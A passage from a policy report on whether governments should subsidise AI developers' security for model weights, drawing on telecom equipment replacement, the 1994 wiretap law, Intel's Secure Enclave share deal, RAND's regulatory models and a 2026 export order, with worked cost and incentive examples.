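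Inspectors and investigators found problems that would not have appeared in payment records. A Texas carrier certified that it had disposed of all its Chinese equipment, although it had lost some. The FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026) records that the company had not asked for money to remove or dispose of the missing equipment, cooperated once the FCC found out, and paid $10,000 to settle the case. Utah Broadband paid $11,000 because it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for Stealth Communications, which refused to let inspectors into two sites.

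These sums are tiny compared with the cost of replacing a network. Having to repay everything is a much stronger threat, but a regulator may hesitate to bankrupt a small carrier over a few missing pieces of equipment. It might be just as reluctant to demand billions back from one of a handful of frontier AI developers. It would also be harder to prove that model weights had been copied than that a radio was missing.

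### Whether it was fair to pay

The programme compensated carriers that had bought Chinese equipment but gave nothing to those that had paid more to avoid it. In a hypothetical example, two carriers need identical networks, and one pays $6 million for Huawei equipment while the other pays $8 million for a European brand. If the first must then replace its network at a cost of $8 million, only that carrier receives compensation.

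| Share of replacement cost the government pays | Total cost to the Huawei buyer | Total cost to the other carrier |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14 million | $8 million |
| 39.5% | $10.84 million | $8 million |
| 75% | $8 million | $8 million |
| 100% | $6 million | $8 million |

In this example, full funding leaves the Huawei buyer $2 million better off than its more careful competitor, and with a newer network. But from 2022 until 2025, when the government offered only 39.5% of the replacement cost, the Huawei buyer would have been worse off. The two carriers would pay the same if the government covered 75%, not counting the disruption of rebuilding a working network.

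The main defence of the programme is that the carriers bought the equipment lawfully. Before the FCC's 2019 ban, they could even use federal subsidies to buy from Huawei. The government then changed the rules to benefit the whole country, and it seems unfair to make a few rural carriers and their customers pay for that. Compensation was also practical, since a bankrupt carrier can't replace its network.

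This defence is weaker for carriers that bought the equipment after October 2012, when the House Intelligence Committee publicly urged American network operators to use suppliers other than Huawei and ZTE. The purchases were still allowed, but compensating these carriers in full gives companies a reason to ignore such warnings, since they can expect the government to pay if the risk turns out to be serious. Congress limited this problem by excluding equipment bought after 30 June 2020, the day the FCC designated the two suppliers as threats.

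A fund for AI security could be unfair in the same way. If one developer had paid for SL4 itself and the government then paid its competitors to catch up, the first developer would have lost money by acting early. Developers that expected such a fund might also delay their own spending. The government could avoid this by paying a fixed amount to every developer that reached a given level, no matter when, but some of the money would then pay for work already finished.

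The argument that the state changed the rules is persuasive for an AI developer whose lawful data centre cannot meet a new SL5 requirement, but much less so for one that neglected SL2 or SL3. This is because a company with valuable secrets should expect criminals to try to steal them.

### The wiretap law of 1994

An older law avoided much of this unfairness. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to ensure that police with legal authority could still intercept calls as networks became digital. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. Carriers generally had to pay to modify later equipment themselves, though they could ask for help if the FCC ruled that a modification was not reasonably achievable.

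Carriers had not caused the problem by choosing a riskier supplier, so compensating them did not reward a bad decision. The cut-off came only about two months after the law passed, so carriers had little time to install more equipment at the government's expense. Carriers that bought equipment after that date knew about the requirement and could plan for the cost.

The payments still produced slow results. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, reports that by March 1998 carriers had modified no equipment under the law and the FBI had paid them nothing, because the two sides disagreed about what the law required. The audit also found that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew what share of equipment complied, and that the FBI's cost information was too poor to show whether the spending had been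 reasonable.

Most of the money went to manufacturers, which could develop a modification once for many carriers to use. DOJ OIG's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) put the payments and commitments to manufacturers at about $450 million. Yet after more than nine years, the FBI still had no agreements with carriers to use the modifications at its priority locations. It later reached agreements with Verizon and BellSouth and paid $4.5 million to activate the software. Nevo's programme would develop security tools before deciding who must use them, so it could also pay for tools that companies have not agreed to install.

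The cut-off date would be useful in AI security too. A government could pay to upgrade data centres built before it announced a new standard, and require owners to pay for protection in later ones. It would soon stop paying for old chips, but might have to help with old buildings for much longer. The government would need to set the date no later than the announcement, or companies could rush to finish cheap, poorly protected data centres in time to qualify for help.

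## Intel and the US government's Secure Enclave programme

In 2024 the US government announced an award to the chipmaker Intel, called Secure Enclave, for trusted American production of advanced chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The market had not supplied this production, whereas rural carriers had received public money to replace equipment they already had. A year later a new administration renegotiated the award together with a larger factory grant, and Intel gave up about 10% of its shares in return for money it had already been promised.

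### Why the Pentagon could not simply order the chips

Military buyers prefer a domestic source because a foreign supplier could tamper with chips or stop delivering them in a war. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. But the armed forces buy too few chips to pay for a modern factory. According to Intel, two new factories in Arizona had nearly $20 billion of buildings and equipment by June 2026 and were still partly under construction. A company can recover that much only by making huge numbers of chips for ordinary computers and data centres.

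The government therefore paid a commercial manufacturer to make trusted chips as well. It had started with prototypes under a Pentagon programme called RAMP-C, in which defence companies designed and tested chips made with 18A, Intel's most advanced production process. ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* describes Secure Enclave as the next step, moving to volume production.

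Intel (2024) announced the award of up to $3 billion in September 2024. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. Intel's main qualification was that it was the only American company that both designed and manufactured the most advanced logic chips, according to Intelligence Community News' *Intel awarded up to $3B for Secure Enclave*. The government could have approached TSMC of Taiwan or Samsung of South Korea, which were building factories in the United States, but it would then have depended on a foreign-owned company for its most sensitive chips.

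Fortune (2024) reported that other chipmakers objected to the choice of Intel, that some in Washington worried about relying on one company, and that agencies and Congress disagreed over the funding.

### The factory grant and its conditions

Intel's larger award was for ordinary commercial production. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to give the company up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, according to its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel*. They had provisionally agreed on $8.5 billion in March.

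Intel had to reach milestones, such as finishing construction or meeting production targets, before each payment. The contract also set conditions on profits, foreign business and the use of the money. The share deal of August 2025 removed several of them, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors that the deal was complete.

| Original condition | After the share deal |
|---|---|
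| Intel reaches project milestones before it is paid | Removed |
| Intel shares a project's cash flow with the government above set thresholds | Removed |
| Intel follows set workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| The government can claw back money | Removed from the contract for the $2.2 billion already paid, but the government may still seek repayment if Intel breaks a remaining condition |
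| Intel does not spend the award on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Intel limits expansion of chip production in certain countries, such as China | Kept |
| Intel limits joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Intel does not sell control of the company to prohibited buyers | Kept |

The surviving limit on buybacks is weak because it covers only the government's money. Intel could spend the award on a factory and use the cash it would otherwise have spent there to buy back shares. The limits on foreign expansion and licensing are harder to avoid, because they restrict what Intel does regardless of which money it uses.

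### From grants to shares

Intel had received about $2.2 billion of the factory grant by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest to renegotiate. On 7 August, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 10% of the company and that Tan had replied, "I would consider that," according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel’s Tricky Dance With Trump*. The Commerce Department made its proposal on 18 August, and Intel signed on 22 August.

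Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the signing gives the terms:

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares for the government | Price per share | When the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the factory grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | When the deal closed, on 27 August |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | As Intel receives payments for its work |
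| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 on average | |

Together these shares came to 9.9% of Intel. The government also got a five-year right to buy about 5% more at $20 a share if Intel came to own less than 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips. The government got no seat on the board, and it normally has to vote as the board recommends.

The government paid Intel the $5.695 billion as reimbursement, after Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the subsidised projects. The government could therefore no longer withhold that money until a particular factory was working, whereas the Secure Enclave money still depended on performance.

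However, the deal gave the government a financial reason to let Secure Enclave fail. Intel put the programme's shares into escrow with a third party, which releases them as each payment arrives. If any shares are left when Intel's eligibility ends, the government gets half of them for free and the other half are cancelled, whatever the reason for the missing payments.

Intel's shares were worth about $25 when the deal was signed. At that price, the government would have made about $0.8 billion by paying for all the enclave shares, but about $2 billion by paying nothing and receiving half of them. Paying is more profitable only if the share price is above $40. The Pentagon still had a good reason to continue because it wants the chips, but an agreement to buy security should not make it more profitable for the buyer to withdraw.

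### The shares, the programme and the factories in late 2026

The value of the government's stake in Intel fell from about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 to $24 billion in early November, according to Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (2026). Most of the fall happened before 30 October, but the shares lost 28.58% on that day alone after Intel forecast weak sales, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The stake was worth close to $25 billion by the end of November.

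These figures include shares that the government had not yet received. According to Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, about 24 million shares left escrow in the first nine months of 2026. Intel's accounts imply that nearly 3 million left in 2025. The government therefore held about 301 million shares by late September. They had cost it about $6.2 billion and would have been worth about $17 billion at the late-November price.

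The escrow also gives outsiders a rare measure of progress in a secretive programme. At $20 a share, the 27 million released shares represent about $540 million of payments, so two years after the award Intel had been paid about 17% of the Secure Enclave money covered by the deal. Intel finished RAMP-C in July 2026 and said in its third-quarter results that this would "accelerate momentum for Secure Enclave" (Intel, 2026). There is no public figure for how many enclave chips it has delivered.

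One of the new Arizona factories is operating, but the next is not expected to open until 2028. Better yields and faster production have reduced costs. The foundry's operating loss fell from $2.32 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.85 billion a year later, according to Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026).

Intel is still the foundry's main customer. Outside customers provided $467 million of the foundry's $11.2 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of that $467 million probably came from Altera, a chip business Intel used to own outright, which paid Intel $320 million for manufacturing in the same period.

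The government's gain came partly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The rising share price increased the cost of Intel's promise to hand over enclave shares for $20 each, and Intel recorded a $13.6 billion loss on these shares in the first half of 2026. No cash left the company, but without the promise Intel would have reported a second-quarter profit instead of a large loss.

### Security at a known price

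Secure Enclave looks like a good way to buy security. The government set a maximum price of about $3.2 billion and pays as Intel does the work. Intel's obligation also remained in force through a change of administration and the renegotiation of the factory grant.

But the price depends on Intel keeping its factories open. Its foundry lost $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the whole enclave award. If Intel could no longer bear such losses, the Pentagon would have to find more money or lose its supplier. The cost of trusted chips therefore includes some of the cost of keeping the foundry in business, and no contract limits how high that could go.

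The government can buy more shares if Intel gives up control of the foundry. This right is a partial safeguard because it would make a sale more expensive for the other shareholders, but it would not stop Intel from closing a factory. PC Gamer's *Intel warns its deal with the US government may be bad for* cites an analysis by the investment bank Morgan Stanley suggesting that the clause even anticipates a sale.

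### Support for a struggling company

Intel badly needed cash in 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told the Hindustan Times, "Intel needs a lot of help, and the U.S. needs Intel." The government's case for supporting Intel rests on the country's need for the company, because without it the United States would have no domestic company able to develop and make the most advanced logic chips.

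Under the share deal, Intel had to issue shares in return for money it had expected to get anyway. Some analysts thought this would leave the company worse off unless it also found new customers. The deal did give Intel the factory money sooner, which mattered because the company was short of cash. Intel's position later improved enough for it to raise $23 billion from a public share offering in the third quarter of 2026, though nobody can tell how much the government's support contributed to investors' confidence.

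Rivals have reason to object to the government's stake in Intel as well as the original award. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that a government stake in one company puts its competitors at a disadvantage, even if they are more promising. It also warns of corruption. The government sets tariffs and export rules for the whole industry, and now profits when Intel does well.

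According to court papers described in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro encouraged Intel's board to consider how a friend in the administration might help it with customers. The papers do not show that the government then pressed any customer to buy from Intel.

### New terms after signature

The papers come from a lawsuit that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, filed in March 2026. He argues that the directors gave away valuable shares to get money Intel had already won, and that the Commerce Department had no authority to demand the shares. He wants the court to undo the agreement.

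According to Intel's notes, Shapiro warned the chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal "will have consequences" he could not predict. The board described the terms as unattractive in its minutes, but approved them within days. The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reports that Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute called this "straight-up coercion".

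Intel's lawyers reply that the directors did negotiate and got better terms, including faster payment. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act lets the secretary decide the terms of funding agreements. Lawyers and bankers who studied the act in 2025 told the New York Times that it might not allow the government to turn grants into shares. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, and the court had issued no public ruling by late November.

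The government also says taxpayers got a good deal. Trump wrote that the United States "paid nothing" for the shares, while Intel, in its announcement, described the grant money as an $8.9 billion investment. Trump's claim makes sense if the government already owed Intel the grants, but that would support Paisner's complaint. If it didn't owe them, the government paid for the shares, at a discount to the market price.

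The original contract would already have given taxpayers part of the cash flow from very profitable projects. The shares have so far been worth far more on paper, but their value depends on the whole company, including its PC business, rather than on the factories the public paid for.

Even if the court finds the new terms lawful, the next company to receive such an offer may trust it less. The developer in the earlier hypothetical needed slightly more than $1.5 billion before it would buy defences costing $3 billion. Suppose it now sees a 25% chance that a later administration will refuse to pay. A promise of $1.6 billion is then worth only $1.2 billion to it, and the government would have to promise more than $2 billion to persuade it to buy the defences. Paying earlier would reduce the developer's risk, but the government could no longer withhold the money if the work was poor.

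Contracts with the government give companies only limited protection. Intel warned its shareholders that the Commerce Department could amend the share agreement without Intel's consent to comply with new federal laws, and that Intel might not be able to enforce a contract against the government.

### From protected chips to protected weights

Secure Enclave's method of payment would suit an AI security programme. A government could pay a lab in stages as the lab built an isolated network or moved its model weights into a protected building.

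Progress would be harder to judge at an AI lab than at Intel. The Pentagon can count the chips it receives and test whether they work, but a lab could complete every stage of its security work on time and still have its model weights stolen without noticing.

A secure chip line can also work alongside less secure ones, because theft or sabotage on a line making PC chips does not necessarily affect the military's order. A lab, however, has to protect every copy of its weights. A second chip supplier would also make the Pentagon safer if Intel failed, whereas a second lab with an equally good model only gives spies another target.

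Military chip designs are a closer comparison to AI model weights because they are also files, and Intel has to keep foreign spies from copying or altering them. Its methods might be useful to an AI lab, but neither Intel nor the government has published them.

Intel was also in a weak bargaining position. An AI developer with plenty of private money could refuse a security payment that required it to give up shares, especially if it had many customers abroad. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions.

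## What governments could require in return, and how much control that gives them

A government that pays for security can ask for shares in return, among other things. The cases so far include seven kinds of condition, and an AI programme could combine several of them.

| Condition | Purpose | How the government enforces it | How it can fail | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Define what the money buys | Pays, licenses or buys only if the company meets it | It covers some copies of the weights but not others, or goes out of date | Nuclear plants, defence suppliers |
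| Audits and test attacks | Find out whether the defences work | Sets deadlines for fixing what testers find | The company helps design the test or knows when it is coming | Mock attacks on nuclear plants |
| Matching payment | Make the company spend its own money carefully | Pays its part of a bill only after the company has paid | The company counts spending it had already planned, or can't afford its part | Telephone carriers, when their fund ran short |
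| Clawback | Take away the gain from breaking the terms | Demands repayment | Officials don't want to bankrupt a company they need | Telephone carriers, Intel's first contract |
| Share ownership | Give taxpayers part of the profit | Receives shares as it pays | The government profits from the company's sales whether or not its secrets are safe | Intel |
| Priority access | Let the state use a model early or ahead of other customers | Writes the right into a contract | Each extra copy gives thieves another target | Early access under the June 2026 order, which is voluntary |
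| Limits on conduct | Stop the company from undoing the protection, for example through a foreign sale | Withholds payment or goes to court | Officials use the limits for unrelated aims | Intel's limits on expansion in China |

Of the conditions a government could set, only a security standard and independent tests directly protect model weights. A government could own a tenth of a developer and get early access to its models while a foreign state was copying the weights. If officials can win only a few concessions, they should ask for a strict standard and independent tests before they ask for shares.

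Independent tests matter because companies are unreliable judges of their own security. Mitch and colleagues found examples in several industries. The Pentagon at first let suppliers vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits of a sample in 2019 found gaps as basic as missing multifactor authentication. When the US health department began checking healthcare organisations itself, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Outside checks can also fail. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used for security certification missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses were still certified.

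### RAND's four models for AI

The four approaches to AI security that Mitch and colleagues compare draw on the seven regimes they studied (their list of cases has eight entries) and on 17 interviews:

- Government-enforced standards. Congress would pass a law covering developers of high-risk models, with the strictest duties for models that took more than 10²⁶ basic calculations to train. A regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect the labs, and specialists from the NSA or CISA could attack their systems as a test. The regulator could fine a developer that failed to fix its weaknesses, or halt its training of new models.
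- Authorisation for federal use. Developers would need approval before agencies could use their models. This would extend FedRAMP, the existing approval programme for cloud services. The developer would choose an accredited assessor, and its approval might last two years.
- Industry certification. A consortium of developers would write the standards and accredit the auditors. Developers could choose whether to join, but members would have to accept its rulings or lose their certificates.
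- Voluntary collaboration. Companies would decide on their own security, with help from the government on standards, threat intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
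| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The security ratings seem to depend more on how many developers each policy option covers than on its strictest requirement. Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards above the authorisation scheme, even though the standards would aim for roughly SL3 and SL4, while the scheme's top tier, for AI models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5. This is partly because a developer could not avoid enforced standards by refusing to sell to the government.

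The proposed fines might be too small to change a large developer's mind. They start at $100,000 and reach $10 million for the worst violations, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. The developer in the earlier hypothetical example needed a $1.5 billion incentive, and a fine capped at 2% could reach that amount only if the developer's annual revenue were at least $75 billion. The power to halt training is therefore a much stronger threat.

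These ratings are judgements about regimes that don't yet exist. The ratings of the burden on industry are especially uncertain because Mitch and colleagues interviewed relatively few current employees of AI labs.

### Which model could carry a subsidy

Authorisation for federal use would be the easiest place to start. Officials could add security requirements to existing procurement rules, pay developers that met them, and stop paying any developer that lost its approval. The payments would also give more developers a reason to join, which would reduce this approach's main weakness.

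As with defence contracts, the approval would have to cover the developer's own systems as well as the government's copy of the model. Federal agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but that approval doesn't require developers to apply all the same controls to the systems where they build the models.

Government-enforced standards would be better in the long run, because no leading developer could opt out and become the easiest target. A subsidy could pay for protection beyond what the law required, which would reduce the burden on industry. However, Congress would have to pass both the law and the budget, and it could lose interest later. In 2023 it let the legal authority for chemical plant security rules expire, and CISA can no longer enforce them.

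Industry certification is a poor basis for public payments because developers would set the standards they had to meet to get the money. Voluntary collaboration suits non-cash help, but it gives officials no standard to hold developers to before paying them.

### Draft terms for one developer

Suppose the government offers the developer in the example $1.6 billion towards its $3 billion defences. The developer pays the other $1.4 billion, which is slightly less than the defences are worth to it. Meanwhile, public agencies come to rely on its model and can't easily replace it. The agreement might have six terms:

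1. The developer brings every copy of the model's weights to SL5 within three years, in agreed stages. If it misses a stage, the government withholds the next payment. Agencies can keep using the model, but its weights remain exposed, and the lost money may delay the work further.
2. Government specialists attack the developer's systems twice a year without warning. The developer fixes critical flaws within 30 days. If it fails to do so, it can't start training its next model. This hurts the developer without interrupting current services, although agencies also have to wait longer for the next model.
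3. The government pays $8 of every $15 the developer spends on the agreed work. If the developer includes spending unrelated to the agreement, the government deducts the excess from later payments. This is the easiest breach to correct, because it affects nobody's access to the model.
4. The developer maintains the defences for ten years. If it abandons them, it repays a share of the grant that falls by a tenth each year. After four years it would owe 60%, or $960 million. Officials might hesitate to demand this from a company whose model they need.
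5. If either side ends the agreement, the developer continues to serve named public agencies for another 12 months. A court might take too long to enforce this, so the agencies need a second supplier or a sealed copy of the model at a government site. The sealed copy would need SL5 protection too.
6. The developer gives notice before it sells control of the company or moves weights abroad. The government can object only if the move increases the risk of theft. A court may be able to block or reverse a sale, but nobody can recall weights after a foreign state has copied them, so technical limits on moving the files must support this term.

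The fourth term's threat to reclaim the money could be too weak, even though the sum is large. Suppose that after four years the developer could save $500 million in research time by relaxing its network's isolation. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that officials will demand the $960 million, its expected loss from breaking the rule is $192 million, so it has a financial reason to break it.

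A smaller but more certain penalty would work better. The government could hold back $600 million of its contribution until the agreement ends, and the developer would automatically lose that money if an independent assessor found a serious breach. If the developer thought a breach carried a 90% chance of losing the money, its expected loss would be $540 million, more than it would save by breaching the agreement. But money that arrives years later is worth less to the developer, so the government would have to promise more than $1.6 billion in total.

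The draft leaves out shares in the company and priority access because neither would make the weights harder to steal. It also gives the government no say over ordinary customers or how the model answers questions. A developer would have good reason to insist on these limits.

### From payment to control

Even this agreement would give officials a close view of the developer's work. Specialists who attack its systems to test them would learn about its models as well as its defences. If an agency also vetted staff, it could exclude a researcher on secret evidence that the company could not challenge. If officials could reject customers as security risks, they could use that power to punish a company's political allies or favour its competitors.

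The government might also use its position to take over development. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act could allow this without formal nationalisation. The president can use the act to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control how the market distributes essential materials and services. The government could reserve most of the available computing power for its own project, which would in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

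Fist proposes using the same act to get developers their turbines and transformers sooner. A developer that relied on this help would be in a weak position if officials later threatened to withdraw it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a less intrusive approach. They want governments to hire experts, gather information and develop ways of testing models before deciding how strictly to regulate. For model weights, they recommend thorough but voluntary security standards. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost. They contrast their approach with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US government eventually ban private companies from developing the most transformative AI and run its own project instead.

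Their approach would give officials less opportunity to abuse power, and the expertise would be useful whatever policy followed. But the most careless developers could ignore voluntary standards.

### What the government can do without paying

A company that refuses public money can still face government pressure. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, that week. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

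The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* points out that the order came ten days after Trump set up a voluntary process for vetting new models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in his letter but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software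 flaws.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible reason, a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that before this order, the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Congress was already considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that the department may not have had it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to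 overturn the order.

On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. By 30 June, it had lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

In less than three weeks, the government had interfered with Anthropic's staff, customers and products without giving it any money. This weakens the argument that a security subsidy would introduce state control to an independent industry. The order also shows that government control does not automatically improve security. It restricted who could use the models, but no known part of it required better protection for the weights. If Anthropic's foreign employees included security staff, the order could have made the weights harder to protect.

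A subsidy could still give officials more influence than they have now. An export order is visible, and the people it harms can challenge it in court. But an official can pressure a company privately by delaying a security payment, and a company that needs the money may prefer to give in.

A written agreement could reduce this danger by requiring officials to give reasons, allow time to respond and accept review by someone outside the agency. Part of Anthropic's complaint in June was that no such process existed. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures. Hoefer warns that separate enforcement decisions can accumulate into a set of rules without the public consultation that normally precedes regulation. An agreement would not remove this risk, because the government could still use its other legal powers.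 Officials may also try to renegotiate a signed contract, as they did with Intel.

### The September 2026 accord

The White House took a much softer approach on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

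Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. It monitors its models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but there will be no government-appointed auditor or common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord emphasises risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. These differ from the theft of weights, so a company might receive a good audit while its model remained easy to steal.

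On RAND's scale, the accord falls between voluntary collaboration and industry certification. It provides for outside audits but issues no certificate that a company could lose by failing one. Public criticism may still influence a company that breaks its promise, if the public learns of it. ABP Live notes that the accord's wording would allow some of the commitments to become law later.

Developers also disagree about how much power an outside evaluator should have. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework would require the government to evaluate a model before its release, but the evaluator could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published days later, would let the government block or reverse a release if the model failed its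 tests.

OpenAI's framework would also require annual audits by private firms. Khan points out that the audits would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. She suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent for an industry with only about five frontier labs.

Because so few labs would receive security subsidies, a government could afford to employ the security assessors directly and keep them separate from the officials who rely on the labs' models. The assessors could then report that a lab had failed without worrying about losing a client or a useful supplier.

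## Whether public money replaces private spending

Even under strict terms, a government can pay for security that a developer would have bought anyway, which economists call crowding out. Public money can also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will bear part of the cost of a failure. Finally, companies may postpone defences because they hope a programme will soon pay for them.

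A developer may save money by delaying security spending while exposing society to much larger losses. Suppose it plans to spend $1.2 billion on security this year but expects the government to start paying half of such costs next year. Waiting would save it $600 million. If the defences would have cut this year's risk of theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, as in the earlier invented example, waiting adds $500 million to its expected losses. The developer therefore waits, which adds $5 billion to the expected losses of society, which has $100 billion at stake.

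### A match that costs more than it adds

Additionality is the amount of security that exists only because of the public money. Suppose a developer would spend $1.2 billion on security unaided, but total spending would rise to $2 billion if the government paid half of every dollar. The government would pay $1 billion and get $0.8 billion of added security. The other $0.2 billion would replace private money, since the developer's own spending would fall from $1.2 billion to $1 billion.

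The government could instead pay half of any spending above a baseline of $1.2 billion. Each additional dollar of security would still cost the developer 50 cents, so the developer would have the same reason to increase its spending to $2 billion.

| What the government pays | Public cost | Developer's cost | Added security | Public cost per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all spending | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.25 |
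| Half of spending above the true baseline, $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.50 |
| Half of spending above a claimed baseline, $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.75 |

The last row shows that the developer gains 50 cents for every dollar by which it understates its baseline. It could keep the salaries of engineers who work partly on security in its product budget until the programme starts, then move those salaries to its security budget. It could also delay a large purchase until after the baseline year. Airlines had the same incentive when Congress tied their screening charge to their past spending, and they reported much less than federal auditors estimated they had spent.

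Officials can't solve this by choosing a high baseline to be safe. In the example, the developer values its first extra dollar of security at $1 and its last at 50 cents. If the value falls evenly in between, the $0.8 billion of extra security is worth $0.6 billion to it. With a baseline of $1.6 billion, the government would contribute $0.2 billion and the developer would pay the other $0.6 billion, so it would just break even. With any higher baseline, the developer would lose money on the extra security and wouldn't buy any of it. A government that doesn't know the true figure should probably set the baseline low and accept some waste.

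A baseline also goes out of date quickly in this industry. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A company growing at a similar rate would increase its security spending without help. If the developer in the example would have spent $1.8 billion unaided by the programme's second year, a baseline still fixed at $1.2 billion would give it $0.3 billion without any extra spending on its part. Officials could instead set the baseline as a share of the company's computing costs, so that it rises as the company grows.

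### Evidence from research funding

Economists have studied crowding out, in which public money replaces private spending, most closely in research and development. The review *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) compared 33 sets of results from 35 years of work. In 11 of them, public money on balance replaced private money.

Public money appeared to replace private spending in 9 of the 19 results for firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries. David and colleagues give two reasons why the broader studies may understate this effect. Governments and companies both put money into promising technologies, so their spending can rise together without either causing the other. Public funding can also raise researchers' wages, which increases private spending even if companies do no more research.

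The wage effect matters for AI security because few specialists can defend a lab against a foreign state. If a government subsidised several labs at once, they might bid against each other for the same people. Their reported security spending would rise sharply, but part of the increase would be higher pay for work already being done.

David and colleagues also explain why government contracts can replace private spending. A company that hopes to win government work may pay for research to improve its bid, and it can stop paying once the government funds that research directly. Similarly, a developer that would have improved its security to win a Pentagon contract could stop paying for those improvements once the government funds them.

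In a study described in the review, Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms about energy technology in the early 1980s. An extra dollar of federal money led the firms to add 6 cents of their own over two years. When federal money fell by a dollar, they cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and by another 19 cents in the third. The sample was small and the findings relied on what executives told the researchers, but companies could similarly cut their own security spending when a short government programme ended.

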